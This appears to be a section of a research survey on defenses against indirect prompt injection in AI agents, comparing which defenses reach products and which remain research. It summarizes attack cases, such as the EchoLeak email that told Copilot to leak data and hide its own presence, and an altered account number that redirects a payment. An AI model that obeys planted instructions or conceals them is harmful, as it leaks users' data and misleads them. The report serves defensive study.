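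Many failures are probably never recorded publicly. Companies pay outside researchers to report flaws through bug-bounty programs, and can fix those flaws without publishing anything. Google has such a program for its AI products. Microsoft writes that indirect prompt injection is one of the most common techniques in the AI flaws reported to it, but doesn't say how many reports it receives. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it affects security, for example by leaking data. If planted text only makes Copilot give a bad summary, Microsoft wouldn't record a vulnerability, even though the defense failed.

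Victims may not notice a leak either. Reddy and Gujral explain that the EchoLeak email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so an employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Microsoft's records for the claim that nobody exploited the flaw.

Public databases can also make the opposite error and present demonstrations as attacks. The AI Incident Database's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) reproduces Invariant Labs' post as an incident report, although the researchers attacked only their own account. The OECD monitor classified the leaks of April 2026 as an incident because somebody had exploited the flaws in practice and extracted data, but that could describe either a theft or a researcher's test.

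A failure rate can't be calculated from case reports. A rate for Copilot's detector, for instance, would require the number of malicious emails that reached it and the number that got through, and the reports contain neither. The reports also come from researchers who succeeded, since teams that fail to break a product seldom publish. Four Copilot entries in about a year could mean that Copilot is unusually weak, that it attracts more researchers than its rivals, or that Microsoft publishes flaws that other companies fix quietly.

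## Which defenses are used and which are mainly cited

Companies choose what to publish about their defenses and failures, so any public record of adoption is incomplete. It still shows which defenses a company says it runs and which appear mainly in other researchers' papers. The table places 13 defenses on the scale from paper to product. Each placement is a minimum because it is based on the best source for that defense, not a complete search of every company's documentation.

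The last column shows how many of four broad comparisons ran the defense. The four are AgentDyn, AutoDojo, the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues, and the tests in the *Landscape* survey by Wang and colleagues. Unlike a citation count, this number excludes papers that only mention the defense.

| Defense | Highest documented step | Strongest source | Date of evidence | Comparisons (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
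| Spotlighting | In use in a named product (Chrome's agent) | Parker | December 2025 | 4 |
| Instruction hierarchy | In use in a named product (GPT-4o mini) | OpenAI | July 2024 | 0 |
| FIDES | Experimental feature (Agent Framework) | Microsoft | May 2026 | 0 |
| Prompt Guard | Packaged component | Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| Progent | Code released | Narisetty and colleagues | 2026 | 3 |
| PIGuard | Code released | AutoDojo tests | 2026 | 3 |
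| CaMeL | Code released | SourcePulse | May 2026 | 2 |
| DRIFT | Code released | Wang and colleagues | October 2025 | 2 |
| MELON | Code released | Wang and colleagues | October 2025 | 2 |
| Meta SecAlign | Code released (a trained model) | AgentDyn tests | 2026 | 2 |
| StruQ | Code released | StruQ paper | August 2025 | 1 |
| DataSentinel | Paper; code status unclear | Nasr and colleagues | 2025 | 1 |
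| Task Shield | Paper only | Wang and colleagues | October 2025 | 1 |

How often researchers test a defense is a poor guide to whether a product uses it. None of the four comparisons ran FIDES or the instruction hierarchy, although their makers have put both into named software. Three ran PIGuard and three ran Progent, but no documented product uses either. Convenience probably explains much of the difference. Anyone can put PIGuard in front of an agent, but the instruction hierarchy is built into OpenAI's models and can't be added to others.

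Citations are also a poor guide to which defenses are used. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (November 2026) cites Spotlighting and FIDES alongside StruQ, SecAlign, CaMeL, Progent, MELON and Task Shield. Its reference list doesn't distinguish defenses that companies have shipped from those that exist only as research code.

The sources in the table don't name any product that uses the bottom nine defenses, but some company may still use them. Zhang (2026) points out in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that companies may keep their protections proprietary, while researchers who find an attack have good reason to publish it. Companies also tend to describe defenses by function rather than by name. For example, Microsoft says that Copilot uses "classifiers", which could mean PIGuard or Microsoft's own detector.

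Many companies publish even less than that. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 agents and found no guardrails described for nine of them. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself, not just the underlying model. For most of the 30, searching the public documentation for a particular research defense would probably find nothing even if the company used it.

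### A count of 21 agent systems

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compared 59 research papers with 21 widely used agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. They used public documents up to April 2026 and counted kinds of control rather than individual defenses.

| Kind of control | Papers | Systems (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
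| Limits on scope, such as permitted folders | 4 | 16 |
| User approval of actions | 5 | 15 |
| Written policies | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels on data, as in FIDES and CaMeL | 8 | 0 |
| Automated checks against the user's intent | 5 | 0 |

Two thirds of the systems have written policies, which account for 13 papers, as many as the two unused categories combined. The paper's numbers therefore support a weaker claim than its conclusion that companies ignore what academics study most.

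The zeros also need qualification. Wang, Li and Tian counted trust labels only if users could see them, so they left out Salesforce's internal data labels. Their count ended weeks before Microsoft released FIDES in Agent Framework, one of the 21 systems. Copilot CLI, another of the 21, now has experimental labels too. As for checks against the user's intent, Google had already described one in Chrome's agent in December 2025.

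Research and products differ most clearly in the kind of policy they use. In most of the 13 papers, ordinary software enforces the rules. Five of the 14 products with policies rely at least partly on plain-language instructions that the agent's own model is supposed to obey, such as the CLAUDE.md file in Claude Code. An injection that takes over the model can make it ignore those instructions. Other products enforce rules in software, but developers or administrators usually have to write them, so ordinary users tend to get the weaker plain-language instructions.

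### Defenses with little or no documented use

StruQ and Meta SecAlign change the model itself. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2025) reports much better resistance to injections with little or no loss of utility. Results were less favorable in later tests with adaptive attacks and with harmless prompts.

Both methods also require access to the model's weights, so a company that pays to use a closed model can't apply them itself. A company that adopts Meta SecAlign has to use the Llama model it is built on. Companies that make models have their own weights, and they may use similar training without naming either method.

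PIGuard, first called InjecGuard, was designed to reduce over-defense, but lost utility is still its main drawback. There is less evidence on DataSentinel, the secret-key detector. Nasr and colleagues tested it without tools, so a company can learn little from their results about how it would affect a working agent.

Task Shield and MELON examine the agent's proposed actions. Task Shield has a language model check whether each tool call serves the user's request, and MELON runs the agent twice. In the *Landscape* tests on GPT-4o-mini, an agent with Task Shield took 3.11 times as long as an undefended one. An agent with MELON took 1.92 times as long and used 2.13 times as many input tokens. Wang and colleagues list no public code for Task Shield, so a company would have to rebuild it from the paper.

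Another obstacle is that many real tasks depend on what the agent reads. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the account named in a file, and an attacker changes the account number. The agent then calls the right tool for the right purpose but pays the wrong person. On AgentPI, a benchmark Wang and colleagues built to test such tasks, MELON and Progent stopped nearly all attacks that switched the agent to another tool, but they did barely better than no defense when the attack changed a tool's argument or misled the agent's reasoning.

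DRIFT and Progent both need a language model to write their rules. Wang, Li and Tian found four papers with model-written policies but no product that uses such policies. But simpler rules similar to Progent's are common in products. Claude Code can block listed commands, and Gemini CLI enforces detailed rules from a configuration file. These products don't need a model to work out the right permissions for every new request, the step at which Progent failed many tasks. The study contains no evidence that the companies took the idea from Progent, and allow and deny lists are much older than agents.

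CaMeL has attracted more interest from practitioners than most of these designs, but that interest does not amount to adoption. To support "enterprise-scale deployment", Tallam and Miller (2025) propose in *Operationalizing CaMeL* to screen the user's prompt, check the agent's output, and rewrite CaMeL's plans in a formally verified language. They would also sort actions by risk. Reading open data would need only a basic check, changing the user's own files might need a quick confirmation, and sending email or money would need CaMeL's full checks and multi-factor approval.

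The paper reports no deployment of CaMeL, with or without these changes. It says that reusing common plans and reading structured data without a model can cut token use and delay by up to half, but cites only "internal tests" that it doesn't describe. It also suggests that risk levels would preserve over 90% of legitimate work, based on access-control tests in cloud systems rather than tests of CaMeL. Its reference for CaMeL wrongly points to a 2023 paper about poisoning training data.

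Tallam and Miller describe obstacles to using CaMeL in production. Each tool needs its own policy function, so a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. CaMeL's use of two models also adds delay. They estimate that an agent processing ten emails might take more than ten seconds, at one to two seconds per model call.

### How practitioners secure their agents

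The most detailed study of practice is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use.

Interviewed teams said they put quality and correctness ahead of security. In the survey, 38% ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The interviewed teams said they got much of their security from limiting what the agent could do. One team's agent investigates faults and writes bug reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Others test an agent's changes in a sandbox first or give it the same permissions as its user. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before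 a person intervened.

These limits do more to prevent damage than data theft. In the survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. An agent that can only read may still leak what it reads, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. About half the agents served a company's own employees, which makes mistakes easier to catch, but an employee's agent may still read email from strangers.

Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through their professional networks, a university course and industry events. Teams with a working agent may also have been more willing to take part. The percentages therefore describe these respondents better than they describe the industry.

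User approval is common in coding agents, but people review requests with varying care. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, and then surveyed 115, about how they understand an agent's actions and decide whether to allow them. Participants were more comfortable allowing limited, low-risk access than access to sensitive data or destructive actions. Their scrutiny also depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

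They also cite an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies written by the users blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. This weakens Wang, Li and Tian's argument that companies rely on people because experience has shown people to be more reliable than automated checks. Approval prompts are also easy to build and leave the decision with the user.

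Sandboxing appears to be far from universal among developers. A survey in *SideKernel* (2026) found that 35 of 68 users of coding agents (51.5%) had never used an isolated environment for them. Of those, nine said the security benefit didn't seem worth the effort, and seven said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient, so those seven may have had some isolation. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The paper also presents a new sandbox, so its author has an interest in showing a need for one.

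Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes filtering a model's input and output as the most common defense against prompt injection, but it gives no sample or count, so its claim can't be compared with the results of these surveys.

### Why some defenses reach products and others don't

Two explanations fit the adoption table best: companies adopt their own researchers' work, and they avoid defenses that stop agents from finishing tasks.

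All four defenses at the top of the table came from large AI companies. Microsoft developed Spotlighting and FIDES, OpenAI developed the instruction hierarchy, and Meta developed Prompt Guard. Each company then offered its defenses to customers or used them in its own models. A company's researchers know its software and can work with the people who maintain it. Zhang makes the related point that universities are better placed to show that a system can be attacked than to ship and maintain protection for it.

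But a company connection doesn't guarantee that a defense will be used in a product. CaMeL came from Google DeepMind, yet Google adopted only part of the idea for Chrome. Chen, the lead author of StruQ and SecAlign, has had support from joint research programs with Google and Meta, but neither method has a documented use in a product. Companies also use defenses developed elsewhere. The clearest product use of Microsoft's Spotlighting is in Chrome.

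Loss of utility may explain some of the exceptions. Spotlighting and Prompt Guard did not lower clean utility on AgentDyn, while DRIFT, PIGuard, Progent and CaMeL lowered it sharply. Companies seem to have adopted the defenses that reduce utility least, even though Spotlighting and Prompt Guard stopped relatively few attacks. FIDES also lowers utility, which may be one reason it is still optional. Meta SecAlign is the main exception to this pattern, because it kept utility high but requires a company to change its model.

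Integration effort explains that case well. Pan and colleagues found that 14 of the 20 interviewed teams used models without additional training, and 17 used closed models. Teams said training takes a lot of work and may have to be repeated when the underlying model changes. Designs such as CaMeL are also hard to add to an existing agent. Red Hat notes that trusted and untrusted parts have to be separated for each application, so a platform can't easily supply that separation.

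The effort of adding a defense to an agent only partly explains which defenses in the table are used. Wang and colleagues found that 22 of 41 published defenses plug into an agent from outside, and only seven require large changes to its structure. FIDES has reached a product toolkit and PIGuard hasn't, although PIGuard is much easier to add.

Cost and delay look less important than the *Landscape* figures suggest. Task Shield roughly tripled the running time, but 66% of the deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues could take minutes or longer to respond. Interviewed teams considered the cost of running a model negligible compared with expert labor. Such a delay would be too long for a voice agent but not for one that processes insurance forms overnight. Extra computation is also too common to distinguish the defenses that are used from those that are mainly cited, since 33 of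 the 41 defenses require it and Chrome runs a second model to check its agent's actions.

There is little evidence that licensing strongly affects which defenses are used. CaMeL's unclear license could deter companies from copying its code, but they can write their own version of a published idea, as Microsoft did with FIDES. Spotlighting is the most widely documented defense in the table, yet Wang and colleagues list no public code for it.

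Secrecy is the hardest explanation to test, because a defense that a company uses secretly looks the same in the table as one that nobody uses. Secrecy may also exaggerate the advantage of company research. Microsoft has a reason to mention FIDES when it ships it, but a company that uses a university's detector gains little by naming it and may help attackers prepare.
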